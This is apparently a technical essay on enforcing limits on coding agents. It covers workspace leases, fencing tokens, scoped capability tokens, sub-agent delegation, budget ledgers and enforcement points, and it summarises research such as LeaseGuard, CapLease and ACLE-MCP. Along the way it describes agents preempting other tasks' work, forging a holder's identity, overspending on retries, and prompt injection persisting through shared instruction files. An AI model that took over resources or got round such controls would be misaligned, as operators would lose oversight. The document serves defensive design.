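An advisory lease is a record that agents are expected to respect. With an enforced lease, a mechanism outside the model blocks conflicting actions. The same tool can offer both.

The leases in *pact* are advisory by design. Its developer argues that a mandatory lock can't prevent the ways coding agents fail, such as crashing halfway through an edit or changing files by a route the tool doesn't monitor. A lock can also leave a repository stuck with nobody available to release it, whereas an advisory claim that expires does no harm. This is a good argument against locks that never expire, but an enforced lease expires too. Although advisory leases can work well among cooperative agents, the *ClashBench* results are a reason not to rely on them when an agent has the means and a motive to take over.

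In *dibs*, claims are advisory until someone installs its hooks. One hook runs before Claude Code edits a file and blocks the edit if another agent has claimed the file. Another works with any agent but runs only at commit, after the agent has already changed the files, and Git has an option to skip it. The tool also accepts whatever agent name the caller supplies, so one agent could use another's name. These limits are acceptable for a tool meant to prevent accidents.

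People can also break leases by mistake. An early version of *pact* listed a lease's remaining time ahead of its age. When one lease was 80 seconds old and had 3,520 seconds left, an operator thought the agent had already held it for 3,520 seconds and released a live agent's claim. The tool now lists the age first and shows the holder's note. An override command should also check whether the holder is still working.

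A simple way to enforce the lease on the payments checkout is to mount the directory only in the container of the task that holds the lease. Other tasks then can't reach it, whatever path they try. The shared branch on the server needs its own check, because any agent with push permission can reach the branch from its own workspace.

NVIDIA's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?* describes a managed workstation or virtual machine that one central service creates, starts, stops and decommissions. A signed delegation record limits what an agent may do on one engagement by specifying the task, resources, tools, duration and approval mode. The approval mode might let the agent work alone or require a person to review its writes. Software below the model checks the record at every tool call, and the person who sponsors the agent can revoke it.

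For the payments task, the record could name the repository and branch, allow the test and push tools, and expire after an hour. The design also ties each tool call to four identities: the sponsor, the workspace, the agent and a short-lived credential for that call. If a push goes wrong, the company can trace which agent made it, where it ran and who authorised it.

NVIDIA allows workspaces to keep a user's files for long-running work, so the payments checkout may remain after the agent's hour ends. The company has to decide whether to wipe the checkout or keep it for another engagement with the same user. The published overview describes the architecture without testing it, so it provides no evidence of how well the checks work.

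### How long the lease should last

Suppose the payments lease lasts 30 minutes and the harness renews it every 10 minutes, resetting it to a full 30 each time. If the harness crashes just after a renewal, the next task has to wait the full 30 minutes. If it crashes just before the next renewal is due, 20 minutes remain. In general, the wait is

$$W = L - u, \qquad 0 \le u < r$$

where $L$ is the length of the lease, $r$ is the time between renewals and $u$ is the time since the last one. If crashes are equally likely at any point between renewals, the average wait is $L - r/2$, or 25 minutes.

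The same numbers determine how long an interruption a healthy agent can survive. In the worst case, the network fails just before a renewal is due, with 20 minutes left on the lease. The agent keeps its workspace if the network returns within those 20 minutes and the harness retries at once. The longest interruption an agent is guaranteed to survive is therefore $L - r$.

Shortening the lease to 6 minutes and renewing it every 2 minutes would cut the longest wait from 30 minutes to 6. But the allowance for interruptions would fall from 20 minutes to 4, and the harness would have to renew five times as often. A short lease makes sense for a scarce resource with a reliable connection. If a checkout is easy to copy, the next task can use a new copy, so there is little reason to risk interrupting a healthy agent.

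The harness should send renewals from a separate background process, because a model waiting for a long test run can't make another tool call. OpenIntent offers this kind of automatic renewal. However, automatic renewal can let an agent stuck in a loop keep its lease indefinitely. Checking for progress or limiting the total time a task may hold the workspace prevents this.

Differences between clocks can also lead two agents to use the same workspace at once. Liskov (1991) describes clock synchronisation as keeping any two machines' clocks within some limit $\varepsilon$ of each other, though only with very high probability. Suppose the limit is one minute, and the agent's clock is a minute behind the lease manager's. When the lease expires at 10:30 by the manager's clock, the manager can lease the workspace to another agent. The first agent's clock still reads 10:29, so for the next minute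 both agents can act as if they hold the workspace.

Either of two changes closes this gap if the clocks stay within a minute of each other. The agent can stop when its own clock reads 10:29, which leaves it 29 minutes of use by that clock. Or the manager can wait until 10:31 before reassigning the lease, which raises the longest wait to 31 minutes.

A computer's clock can jump when an administrator or a time service corrects it, as Kleppmann (2016) points out in an analysis of a distributed locking method called Redlock. If the manager's clock jumped forward by more than 20 minutes just after a renewal, the payments lease would expire before the next renewal was due. A timer that ignores such corrections avoids this fault, but it doesn't help when an agent stops running for a while.

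### A write from an agent that lost its lease

Suppose agent A last renewed its lease at 10:00 and is about to push its fix at 10:05, when the developer's laptop goes to sleep. No renewal arrives, so the lease expires at 10:30. The manager gives the work to agent B, which pushes its own changes at 10:40. At 10:45 the laptop wakes, and agent A's program resumes at the instruction where it stopped. It hasn't detected that 40 minutes have passed, so it sends its write and may overwrite B's work.

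Kleppmann explains that checking the expiry just before each write doesn't solve this, because the pause can come between the check and the write. The network can also delay a write that the agent sent in time. Kleppmann cites a GitHub incident in which the network delayed some packets for about 90 seconds.

To prevent this, the lease manager issues a new, higher number each time the lease changes holder. A gets 33 and B gets 34. Each agent sends its number, called a fencing token, with every write. Once the storage service has processed a write with token 34, it rejects A's late write with token 33, even if A doesn't know that its lease has ended. etcd, a data store that many systems use for coordination, comes with two small programs that reproduce the expired-lease fault and this solution.

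Either the resource itself or a gateway that controls all access to it must check the token. Jarmak makes this point for coding agents in particular. A scheduler that checks the lease before sending out work relies on its own information about which agents are active, which is wrong in this situation. The check belongs at the branch, the task records or whatever else the agent might change. A valid token shows only that an agent is the current holder, so the agent's changes still need testing and review.

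A storage service that compares tokens only with the highest one it has received can still accept a write from a previous holder. Suppose B has token 34 and has read the branch but not yet written to it. The service hasn't received 34, so it accepts A's write with 33. B may then overwrite that write with changes based on the older version. Jarmak's rule avoids this by rejecting every token except the current one. This works only if the resource receives notice of each change of holder before the new holder starts reading.

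Many resources that agents use don't check fencing tokens. An ordinary directory accepts a write from any process with permission to make it. For the payments checkout, the lease manager should end A's processes before reusing the directory, or give B a new one. If A is on a laptop that the manager can't reach, only a new directory is safe. For the shared branch, the company could put a gateway that checks tokens in front of the code server and block agents from pushing to the server directly. An outside service that ignores the token can't reject a late request, such as a second order for the same item.

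### Protecting a holder that is still working

Fencing protects a new holder from an old one. *LeaseGuard* addresses the danger seen in *ClashBench*, where the task at risk was still working. It places a broker between the agent's chosen action and the software that carries it out. The broker works out which resource the action affects, even if the action refers to it by another name, and looks for a lease on that resource. It then checks whether the holder is healthy and whether the action would harm it.

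The broker allows harmless actions. It can limit an action that would only slow the holder down, for example by capping its share of the processor. It refuses an action that would destroy the holder's work, and may suggest an alternative, such as another port or a temporary workspace. Someone with authority can issue a single-use override for one task, operation and resource.

The guarantee that Zhu, Yang and colleagues aim for is

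$$\mathrm{Admit}(a,s,\ell) \wedge \mathrm{Active}(\ell,s) \wedge H_A(s) \wedge \mathrm{Foreign}(a,\ell) \wedge \neg\mathrm{Override}(a,\ell) \Rightarrow H_A(\mathrm{Exec}(a,s))$$

Here $a$ is the proposed action, $s$ is the current state of the system, $\ell$ is the lease, and $H_A$ is the health of task $A$, which holds the lease. If the broker admits an action from anyone other than the holder, without an override, while the lease is active and $A$ is healthy, then $A$ must still be healthy after the action runs.

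The researchers tested the system on 60 new conflict scenarios, written around *ClashBench*'s five categories, and fixed the set before running the test. They used two small local models, Qwen3 0.6B and Granite 3.3 2B. In each scenario, the model chose one operation and one resource from a fixed list. The table shows the combined results for both models in the five experimental arms. Safe completion means the requested task succeeded and the holder survived.

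| Arm | Unauthorised preemption | Requested task succeeded | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No protection** | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| **Prompt to preserve existing tasks** | 73.3% | 95.0% | 21.7% |
| **Fixed list of forbidden operations** | 0% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| **One-at-a-time lock on admission** | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| **LeaseGuard** | 0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

Compared with the prompt, LeaseGuard raised safe completion by 70 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60.8 to 79.2. The success rate for the requested task fell by 3.3 points, but the interval for that change ran from a fall of 9.2 to a rise of 2.5, so the experiment doesn't establish whether LeaseGuard reduces task success.

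The admission lock did no better than no protection. It admitted requests one at a time but kept no record of ownership, so each agent could destroy the holder's work when its turn came. The list of forbidden operations protected every holder but also stopped most of the work. It did not check which resource an operation would affect, so it blocked the operation even when nobody else was using the resource. In matching scenarios without a conflict, LeaseGuard let 98.3 percent of tasks succeed.

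Part of LeaseGuard's lead in safe completion came from letting the model choose again after a refusal. In 81 of its 120 conflict runs, the model made a second choice from a list of alternatives, and 73 of those runs succeeded. The prompt arm had no such list. A model given both the prompt and the alternatives might also have completed more tasks safely. The second choice doesn't explain the fall in preemption, because the broker had already refused the harmful action. The broker's decisions took less than a tenth of a millisecond on average in a separate test, but asking the model again added one to three seconds.

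Further tests found two weaknesses in how the broker recognised a live holder. One was that the first version treated a matching task identifier as proof of ownership, so an agent could forge the holder's identifier and destroy its work. The revised version, which produced the results above, also checks the requester's identity, and it rejected the same forgery. That identity has to come from outside the model's output, or the agent could forge it too.

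Both versions of the broker still have the other weakness. If a healthy task misses its renewal and the lease expires, they allow another agent to destroy it. The researchers point out that an expired lease doesn't show that the holder has stopped. They suggest more reliable renewal, a grace period that depends on the holder's health, or a trusted supervisor that can confirm whether the holder is still running. For the payments checkout, a simpler precaution is to treat expiry as permission to start the work elsewhere but not to delete the old directory. That doesn't help with a fixed port or a nearly full disk, where the next task needs the resource the old one is using.

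LeaseGuard also depends on complete mediation, meaning that every action affecting a leased resource must go through the broker. The test models could act only through the broker, but a normal coding agent has a shell, and if that shell can delete the lock file or kill the process directly, the lease offers no protection. The test also did not cover several healthy holders of one resource. The test is good evidence that the rule works when software applies it to every action, but someone still has to do the harder job of making a full coding agent's actions go through such a broker.

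### Cleaning up for the next task

Ending the lease doesn't remove the files and processes the agent left behind. The payments checkout might contain an access token in a configuration file and customer details in a test log, and a test server might still be running in the background. The next agent can access all of these if it gets the same directory. Even when each task has its own checkout, tasks that run under the same account can leave files for one another in the home directory.

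*car-multi* deletes a workspace when the program finishes with it, but a crash can prevent that and leave old files behind. The next run clears any old directory at the same path in worktree mode but not in plain-directory mode, where a new agent with the same name receives the old files. Neither mode saves uncommitted work before deleting the workspace at the end of a run, so the harness has to save it first, by pushing the branch or storing the changes somewhere the next agent can't read.

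Deleting a token from the checkout doesn't invalidate it, and the agent may have printed it in a log or sent it elsewhere, so the company should also revoke any token that doesn't expire with the task. Keeping long-lived credentials out of the workspace is safer still.

Caches are harder because throwing them away makes every task slower. A package cache might hold a library that the previous agent altered, and the next agent's tests would run it. The cache should be read-only to agents, and a separate service should add packages after checking them against known checksums. Build results need the same care, because if agents can write to a shared build cache, a result from one task can end up in another's software even though the two never shared a checkout.

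Altered configuration can affect the next task without any obvious sign. An agent might set the package manager to download from a different registry, or leave a Git hook that runs whenever someone commits. Deleting a worktree doesn't remove a hook from the repository's shared directory. Prompt injection can also persist into later tasks if an agent writes the attacker's text into an instruction file that later agents read. *dibs* lets agents leave lessons and notes for one another. It stores lessons as files that people can review in a pull request, but broadcasts notes without that review.

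For most coding tasks, destroying the workspace and building a new one is simpler than searching it for everything that might have changed. Zhu, Yang and colleagues ran each test in a disposable container with a temporary file system, no network and a read-only base. A company can do much the same with a container built from an approved image and a fresh copy of the repository. But a payments agent needs some network access, and destroying the container won't undo any changes the agent made on the branch or another server.

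If a workspace takes so long to prepare that the company wants to reuse it, the lease manager should end the old processes, save the work and restore a known clean snapshot before marking the workspace free. If any of those steps fails, the workspace must stay out of use until someone has resolved the failure.

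## Issuing and delegating scoped capabilities

A clean container gives the payments agent somewhere to work, but it still needs capabilities for the code server and the package registry.

### References and tokens

Within one computer, a capability can be a reference to an object. When a Unix program opens a file, for example, it gets a small number called a file descriptor. The number refers to an entry in a table that the operating system keeps for that program. The entry records the file and whether the program may read or write it. The program can try other numbers, but a number without an entry does nothing. Sending the number to another program as text doesn't give that program access to the file, because the operating system keeps a separate table for each program.

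The payments agent and the code server don't share an operating system, so the capability has to be a token, a string of data sent with each request. A long random value or a cryptographic signature makes a token hard to forge, but any program that can read the token can copy it. A token that the server accepts from whoever presents it is called a bearer token.

Bucci and colleagues compare several formats. A random string is the quickest to check, because the server only has to look it up, but anyone who wants a weaker version has to ask for a new one. The holder of a signed certificate can write a weaker one for someone else without contacting the server. Signing and checking a long chain of certificates takes more computation, and keyed hashes can do much the same job with less.

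All these formats depend on a secret, and Bucci and colleagues doubt that agents can keep one, since a clever enough prompt might get an agent to reveal it. Alan Karp, who edits their draft, proposes an "Agent Policy Enforcer", an ordinary program that holds the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar design called SUDP, in which a custodian holds the credentials, checks the user's approval against a standard description of the operation, and performs the operation.

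The harness can fill this role for the payments agent by keeping the push token and giving the model only a name for it, such as "push-fix". The name works only through the harness, much as a file descriptor works only through the operating system. Injected text could still persuade the agent to push something harmful, so the capability's terms matter even when the agent can't access the token.

### What a capability should state

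A scoped capability has six main parts: a resource, an operation, constraints such as limits on the arguments, a holder, an expiry and a use limit. The holder is the program that may use the capability, and the use limit is how many times the program may use it before it expires.

Suppose the payments task starts at 10:00 and may last until 11:00. The agent has a fix ready at 10:30, and only then does the harness request the two capabilities that change anything on the code server:

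| Resource | Operation | Constraints | Expiry | Use limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payments repository** | read | none | 11:00 | none |
| **Package registry** | download | packages the project lists | 11:00 | none |
| **Branch "fix-rounding" in payments** | push | no rewriting of earlier commits | 10:50 | 5 |
| **Payments repository** | open a pull request | from "fix-rounding" into the main branch | 10:50 | 1 |

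The holder in every row is the harness running this task. The test runner isn't in the table because it is part of the leased workspace.

Each token also needs an identifier, so that anyone reading the logs can trace an action to the grant behind it. To enforce the use limit, the server must also keep a record of uses. A signature can stop the agent from changing the limit from 1 to 2, but it doesn't show how many pull requests the agent has already opened.

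### Narrowing a token with Macaroons

Suppose the harness has a token for the whole payments repository and needs one that can push to a single branch for 20 minutes. It could pass every request through a proxy or ask the code server for a new token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a third option, in which the harness makes the narrower token itself.

A Macaroon relies on HMAC, a keyed hash function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short value called a tag. Someone without the key can't produce the right tag for a message, and the tag doesn't reveal the key.

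The code server starts with a secret root key $K$ and a random identifier $n$, and computes the first tag. Each restriction, which Birgisson and colleagues call a caveat, then produces a new tag, with the previous tag as the key:

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, n), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the $i$-th restriction and $s_i$ is the tag after adding it. For the payments task, the chain looks like this:

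| Added by | Restriction | New tag | What the token now permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code server** | $c_1$: repository = payments | $s_1$ | any operation on payments |
| **Code server** | $c_2$: time before 11:00 | $s_2$ | the same, until 11:00 |
| **Harness, at 10:30** | $c_3$: operation = push | $s_3$ | pushing to any branch, until 11:00 |
| **Harness** | $c_4$: branch = fix-rounding | $s_4$ | pushing to one branch, until 11:00 |
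| **Harness** | $c_5$: time before 10:50 | $s_5$ | pushing to one branch, until 10:50 |

The finished token contains the identifier $n$, the five restrictions in readable form, and only the last tag, $s_5$.

When a push arrives at 10:40, the code server uses $n$ to find $K$. It recomputes the chain from $s_0$ to $s_5$ and checks that the result matches the tag in the token. It then tests every restriction against the request. This push passes all five. A push at 10:55 fails $c_5$ even though it still satisfies $c_2$, because the earliest expiry always applies.

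Suppose the agent gets this token and wants to remove $c_5$ to gain ten more minutes. The shorter token would need the tag $s_4$, but the agent has only $s_5 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_4, c_5)$, from which it can't recover $s_4$. If it deletes $c_5$ and leaves $s_5$ in place, the server computes $s_4$, finds that it doesn't match $s_5$, and rejects the token. Changing 10:50 to 11:00 fails in the same way.

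The agent can add a sixth restriction by using $s_5$, which it already has, as the next key. But this can only reduce what the token permits, because the server requires every restriction to hold. If the agent added "branch = main", the token would permit nothing, because it already requires a different branch. A restriction that the server doesn't recognise also blocks the request, because the server accepts only conditions it has found to be true.

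The harness still has the earlier token, ending in $s_2$, which still permits any operation on payments until 11:00. An agent that could read this token would have no reason to use the narrower one, so the harness has to keep the earlier token outside the agent's workspace.

A Macaroon can also require proof from another service. The harness could add a condition that the lease manager must confirm that the task still holds its checkout. It would do this in four steps:

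1. The harness creates a new key. It encrypts one copy under the Macaroon's current tag, so that the code server can recover it, and another for the lease manager together with the condition.
2. Before a push, the harness asks the lease manager for proof. If the lease is active, the lease manager uses the key to make a second Macaroon that lasts, say, one minute.
3. The harness binds the second Macaroon to the first and sends both. Without this binding, a dishonest service that received the proof could reuse it elsewhere.
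4. The code server recovers its copy of the key and checks both tokens.

The push capability would then stop working within a minute of the lease ending, and the code server would never have to contact the lease manager.

According to Birgisson and colleagues, López-Alt's *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013) proved three versions of the scheme secure and showed that the encryption in step 1 must detect tampering.

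Macaroons have practical drawbacks too. They are bearer tokens unless a restriction ties them to a holder. Only the service with the root key can check an ordinary Macaroon. Madden's slide deck *Macaroons* (2024) gives the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to use them. The payments harness could narrow its token this way only if the code server, or a gateway in front of it, accepted Macaroons.

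### Doing the same with OAuth

Many services use OAuth instead. An authorisation server issues an access token with one or more scopes, which are labels such as "files:read", and the service checks whether those scopes cover the request. The service decides what each label means, so a scope could in principle allow pushing only to "fix-rounding", though scopes are usually broader.

Token Exchange, an OAuth extension standardised as RFC 8693, lets the harness request a narrower token. The harness sends its existing token to the authorisation server, along with the requested service and scopes. If the server approves the request, it returns a new token. The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower, so the company has to configure the server to enforce this. The harness also has to be online, whereas it can narrow a Macaroon offline. However, the server gives the company a central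 place to record each grant.

The new token can name both the developer and the agent acting for her, or it can make the agent look like the developer, which Bucci and colleagues call impersonation. For them, delegation requires that the company can withdraw the agent's access without withdrawing the developer's, and can tell from the records which of them acted. The company can do neither if the agent uses the developer's own key.

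Token Exchange doesn't stop a thief from using a copied token. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (2023) addresses this by tying a token to a pair of cryptographic keys. The harness keeps the private key and signs a fresh proof for each request. The service checks that the signature matches the key named in the token. WorkOS, a vendor of login software, points out that a copied token is useless without the private key. This protects the payments task if, for example, a malicious package registry receives the task's token and tries to use it at the code server.

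DPoP doesn't change what the token permits. If the private key is in the agent's workspace, an attacker who controls the agent can sign requests with it, so the key should stay with the harness too.

| Mechanism | What it does | Who can narrow the access | Can a thief use a copied token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OAuth scopes** | name types of access | authorisation server | yes |
| **Token Exchange** | issues a new token based on an old one | authorisation server | yes, unless it is also tied to a key |
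| **DPoP** | ties a token to its holder's key | it doesn't affect access | no, without the private key |
| **Macaroon** | adds restrictions to an existing token | any holder | yes, within its restrictions, unless one names the holder |

The authorisation server could issue a narrow token through Token Exchange and tie it to the harness's key with DPoP.

### What the Model Context Protocol settles

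Agents often reach services through the Model Context Protocol, whose authorisation rules build on OAuth. WorkOS (2026) describes the revision of 28 July 2026 as current in September. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, and its rules cover only servers reached over HTTP. A local server that communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment. If the developer starts such a server from her terminal, it can receive her key to all 50 repositories, which is the ambient authority that scoped capabilities are meant to replace.

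The specification requires a client to name the server it wants a token for. Servers that follow the specification must reject any token issued for a different server, and must not pass the client's token on to another service. If the payments agent reaches the code server through a protocol server, the protocol server needs a separate token for its connection to the code server.

The specification is less strict about how much access a token carries. A server should tell the client which scopes a request needs, and the client should ask for only those. If the server doesn't specify them, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, but if a server publishes all its scopes there, clients that fall back on the list will request them all.

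When a token lacks a necessary scope, the server can refuse the request and identify the missing one. The client should then request that scope together with those it requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as useful for long tasks whose needs change. However, the token also tends to accumulate scopes. An agent that needed to write once would still have write access when it went back to reading, unless the harness kept separate tokens for reading and writing.

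The specification has no common format for limiting arguments or the number of uses, and it doesn't require a sub-agent's token to be weaker than its parent's. Zhou and Zhang describe its scopes as coarse-grained compared with research designs that tie a grant to one operation. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026), a vendor's review of the release candidate, lists agent identity, per-request authorisation, delegation and audit among the things left to the server operator. Optional extensions can add mechanisms.

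The specification's main page also has little about stolen tokens. It tells clients to send bearer tokens and doesn't list DPoP among its standards, although WorkOS says the protocol recommends tying tokens to their senders. A company that wants this protection should check that both its client and its server support it.

### Delegating to a sub-agent

Suppose the payments agent starts a sub-agent to write an extra test for the rounding error. The sub-agent needs to read the repository and download packages, but it doesn't need to push or open a pull request. If $O_p$ and $O_c$ are the operations permitted to the parent and the child, and $t_p$ and $t_c$ are the times their access expires, then delegation must satisfy

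$$O_c \subseteq O_p, \qquad t_c \le t_p$$

Each operation here includes its resource and constraints, so permission to push to any branch isn't a subset of permission to push to a single branch. The sub-agent gets two of the parent's four operations, and its access could end at 10:45.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* applies the rule along the whole chain. An agent's authority at any moment is the set of permissions shared by all the unexpired capabilities above it. If the sub-agent started a third agent and gave it a token marked "push", the token would have no effect, because the sub-agent had no permission to push.

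Bucci and colleagues argue that forbidding sub-agents from delegating at all makes matters worse, because agents can easily get round the ban in two ways. An agent can share its credential, which usually covers more than the other agent needs, or it can make requests on the other agent's behalf. In both cases, the requests are logged under the wrong agent. Keeping the credentials in the harness stops agents from sharing them, but agents can still make requests for each other. It is safer to let agents request narrower capabilities for their sub-agents and have the harness record each one.

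If something goes wrong, the company can then follow the records back from the sub-agent to the payments agent and the developer. Bucci and colleagues insist that responsibility has to end with a person or an organisation, since an agent may exist for only a few seconds and can't be punished. They admit that blaming whoever wrote the prompt can be unfair if the prompt was harmless.

### Two sub-agents and one purchase

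Now suppose the task needs test data from a paid service, and the developer permits the purchase of one data set. The payments agent starts two sub-agents, A and B, to look for suitable data. Each gets a capability to buy one data set before 10:50.

Both capabilities pass the subset test, because the parent could also buy one data set before 10:50. But if A and B each use their capability once, the task buys two data sets. The test compares each child only with its parent, so it doesn't account for what the other child may spend. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that any scheme that narrows tokens offline has this problem, since two children can hold the same narrow permission when only one unit is left.

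One solution is to divide the budget in advance. If $b_p$ is the parent's budget and $b_i$ is the share of child $i$, then

$$\sum_i b_i \le b_p$$

With only one purchase available, splitting the budget leaves either A or B with none. If the harness doesn't yet know which of them will find the right data, it can keep the budget in a shared ledger instead. A sub-agent must then reserve a purchase in the ledger before placing an order. Like the lease manager, the ledger checks and records in a single step, called an atomic reservation here, so A and B can't both take the last purchase.

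The reservation also needs a stable request identifier. Suppose A places an order, but the network loses the reply. A can't tell whether the order went through, so it retries with the same identifier. If the seller has already processed that identifier, it returns the original receipt instead of selling a second data set. A seller that does this is called idempotent.

The ledger must not release the reservation just because A has waited a long time for a reply. Zhu and Wang show what can happen if it does, in an example where a budget of two leads to three purchases. With a budget of one, it would go like this:

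| Time | Event | If a timeout releases the reservation | If the reservation stays in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10:31** | A reserves the purchase | none left | none left |
| **10:32** | A places its order, and the order is delayed | none left | none left |
| **10:35** | A's request times out | one available again | none left |
| **10:36** | B asks to buy | B buys a data set | the ledger refuses |
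| **10:37** | A's delayed order goes through | two purchases | one purchase |

In Zhu and Wang's design, every unit of the budget must be in one of six states: available, in transit to another agent, reserved, quarantined because a purchase's outcome is unknown, spent, or forfeited. The totals for the six states must add up to the amount originally issued. A quarantined unit becomes available again only with reliable proof that the purchase didn't happen. If no proof arrives, the task may lose the unit permanently.

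If the network fails and A and B can't reach the ledger or each other, the rule doesn't allow both to be free to make the one remaining purchase. Unless the harness has already given it to one of them, both have to wait. Zhu and Wang support the design with proofs, model checking and crash tests on two processes sharing a database. They didn't test how well language models work under the design, and the guarantee applies only if every purchase goes through the gateway that checks the ledger.

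### Repeated use under fresh tokens

A single agent can also overspend if it gets a new token for each retry. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, give the example of a user who confirms one $500 transfer. The agent receives a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost. The agent asks again, receives a second single-use token and transfers another $500. It has now made two transfers when the user approved only one, even though it used each token only once.

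Their system, CapLease, tracks the user's approval instead of the token. (Despite the name, it issues expiring capabilities, not workspace leases.) It identifies an approval by

$$\alpha = (\sigma, e_u, b)$$

where $\sigma$ describes the user, the operation, its full arguments and the resource, $e_u$ is the particular confirmation the user gave, and $b$ is the number of times the action may happen. If the agent asks again after the lost acknowledgement, CapLease finds the existing record for the same $\sigma$ and $e_u$ and returns it. A new confirmation from the user would create a new record.

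Each permitted use starts as issued. Just before the action, CapLease marks it as prepared in an atomic step that only one request can complete, and gives it a fixed identifier. Once the service returns a receipt with that identifier, CapLease marks the use as committed. After a crash, CapLease resumes the prepared use with the same identifier. A sub-agent's share must come out of its parent's budget.

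Xu and colleagues first measured how often agents repeat an action when they can't tell whether it worked. They tested three model families on 282 high-risk actions, running each action three times under each of four kinds of uncertain outcome, for 10,152 runs in total. Agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8 percent of runs. The rate was 58 percent after a lost acknowledgement, 46 percent after a timeout, 31 percent after an ambiguous result, and 24 percent after delegation or a restart.

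Every run included an uncertain outcome, so these figures don't show how often repeats happen in ordinary use. Retrying after a timeout is often right. The risk comes from issuing a new token for each retry, which the comparison system did whenever an agent asked. CapLease prevented the duplicates in all these cases.

Four other published defences, including SUDP, also issued a fresh grant for the same approval in all 282 test workflows. Most were good at deciding whether the first action was allowed, but that is a separate task from preventing repeated grants for one approval.

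A plain server-side ledger that kept the same records as CapLease, but gave the agent only a reference to them, prevented duplicates equally well. A company can therefore get this protection by adding a reliable database to the tokens it already uses.

CapLease depends on the receiving service to prevent duplicate actions. Xu and colleagues stopped and restarted processes in 12,000 test schedules and found no duplicates when the service was idempotent, but duplicates did occur with a service that ignored the identifiers. CapLease must also recognise when two differently worded calls would have the same effect. Rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent calls it missed from 13.9 to 0.9 percent. CapLease also relies on an earlier check to decide whether an action is allowed. When the researchers deliberately labelled tools that make changes as read-only, 97.1 percent of the security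 test cases ended in an unsafe action.

An agent may be unable to finish its work after a refusal unless the refusal explains the problem. Of 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 with a basic refusal, 37 with structured feedback, and 55 when they also used the reason for the refusal to replan. The ledger steps took less than a millisecond on average, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

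### Checking the program that receives the call

Even when a capability names the right service, the wrong program may handle the call. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to update support ticket T-17 on a remote server. Before the call arrives, the provider rolls the server back to a vulnerable version or routes the call through an undisclosed proxy. The access token is still valid because OAuth doesn't check which software will carry out the request.

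ACLE-MCP also checks the remote workload, meaning the program and configuration that will handle the call. A verifier first examines signed evidence of what is running (attestation). An issuer then creates a short-lived grant that names the approved workload, the sender's key, the operation, the resource and the permitted arguments. Just before the tool runs, a gate on the provider's side checks that the sender holds the key, the workload matches, the evidence is recent enough, and the request is within the grant's limits. Low-risk calls can use ordinary OAuth.

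Ding and colleagues compared five setups on four kinds of normal task and six kinds of attack, with ten runs of each. The attacks included calling the wrong tool, running steps out of order, and changing a request while it was being streamed. All five setups completed every normal task.

| Setup | Attacks blocked | 95th-percentile delay |
|---|---|---|
| **OAuth only** | 0% | 12.20 ms |
| **OAuth, with attestation when connecting** | 0% | 17.30 ms |
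| **Rules based on earlier actions** | 83.3% | 11.06 ms |
| **Capability without a workload check** | 66.7% | 11.57 ms |
| **ACLE-MCP** | 100% | 15.34 ms |

ACLE-MCP's delay was about a quarter longer than OAuth's. But two setups were slightly faster than OAuth despite having more checks, so differences of about a millisecond may be noise.

These six attacks mostly test whether a grant limits the request, and a capability without a workload check stopped four of them. A second experiment gives better evidence about the workload check. Ding and colleagues removed one part of ACLE-MCP at a time and ran 190 attacks against each version. The complete system blocked all 190. Without the workload check and its supporting attestation, 30 attacks that used compromised or substituted programs succeeded. Without proof of the sender's key, 20 attacks that used copied tokens and grants succeeded.

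The evidence also goes out of date quickly. When the gate accepted evidence up to 50 milliseconds old, it blocked every simulated attack that changed the workload after the check. With a 500-millisecond limit it blocked 60 percent, and with a 5-second limit it blocked none. Checking a server only when the agent first connects therefore gives little protection against later changes.

Ding and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves, and their main tests simulated OAuth, the sender's proof and the attestation. Separate trials showed that the design could work with a real OAuth server and a software version of a security chip, but didn't measure performance in production. The results show that each check does the job it was designed for, but they don't show that ACLE-MCP would stop an attacker who used other methods.

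The design also requires the provider to supply the evidence and send every protected call through the gate. For the payments task, where the company runs its own code server, narrow tokens and a reliable ledger are a better place to start. A workload check makes more sense when an agent sends sensitive data or high-risk commands to another company's service.

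## Enforcing the limits outside the model

At 10:40 the payments agent has its fix ready and proposes pushing it to the branch "fix-rounding". It has a capability for that push, but the capability has no effect until something checks the request against it. Five components can make that check: the harness, a credential proxy, the operating system, the network exit and the code server. Each receives different information about the push, so each can block some mistakes and miss others.

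### One push, five enforcement points

The harness receives the proposed call first. If the agent uses a dedicated push tool, the call specifies the repository and the branch, and the harness can block a push to "main". It gets much less detail when the agent uses the shell, because a push inside a test script isn't a separate tool call.

The credential proxy holds the real push token and adds it to approved outgoing requests. When Git pushes over HTTPS, the URL identifies the repository, but the branch name and commits are in the request body. A proxy that checks only the URL can keep the agent out of the other 49 repositories, but it will still add the token to a push to "main". fnox's *Credential proxy*, the documentation for one such tool, describes a log that records each request's method, domain and path but never its body. The log would therefore show a push to payments but not which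 branch it changed.

The operating system controls files, processes and connections, so it can stop Git from opening the developer's key file or connecting to anything except the proxy. These limits also cover programs that the agent's commands start, including the test script. But the operating system can't distinguish a push from a download, because both connect to the proxy.

The network exit is the gateway that all outgoing traffic should pass through. Silverlock notes that the gateway can usually identify the destination and the type of connection. It can check the method or the recipient only if the traffic is readable or a trusted component decrypts it. The gateway can therefore stop the agent from sending the code to an unapproved server, but it usually can't stop a push to the wrong branch on an approved server.

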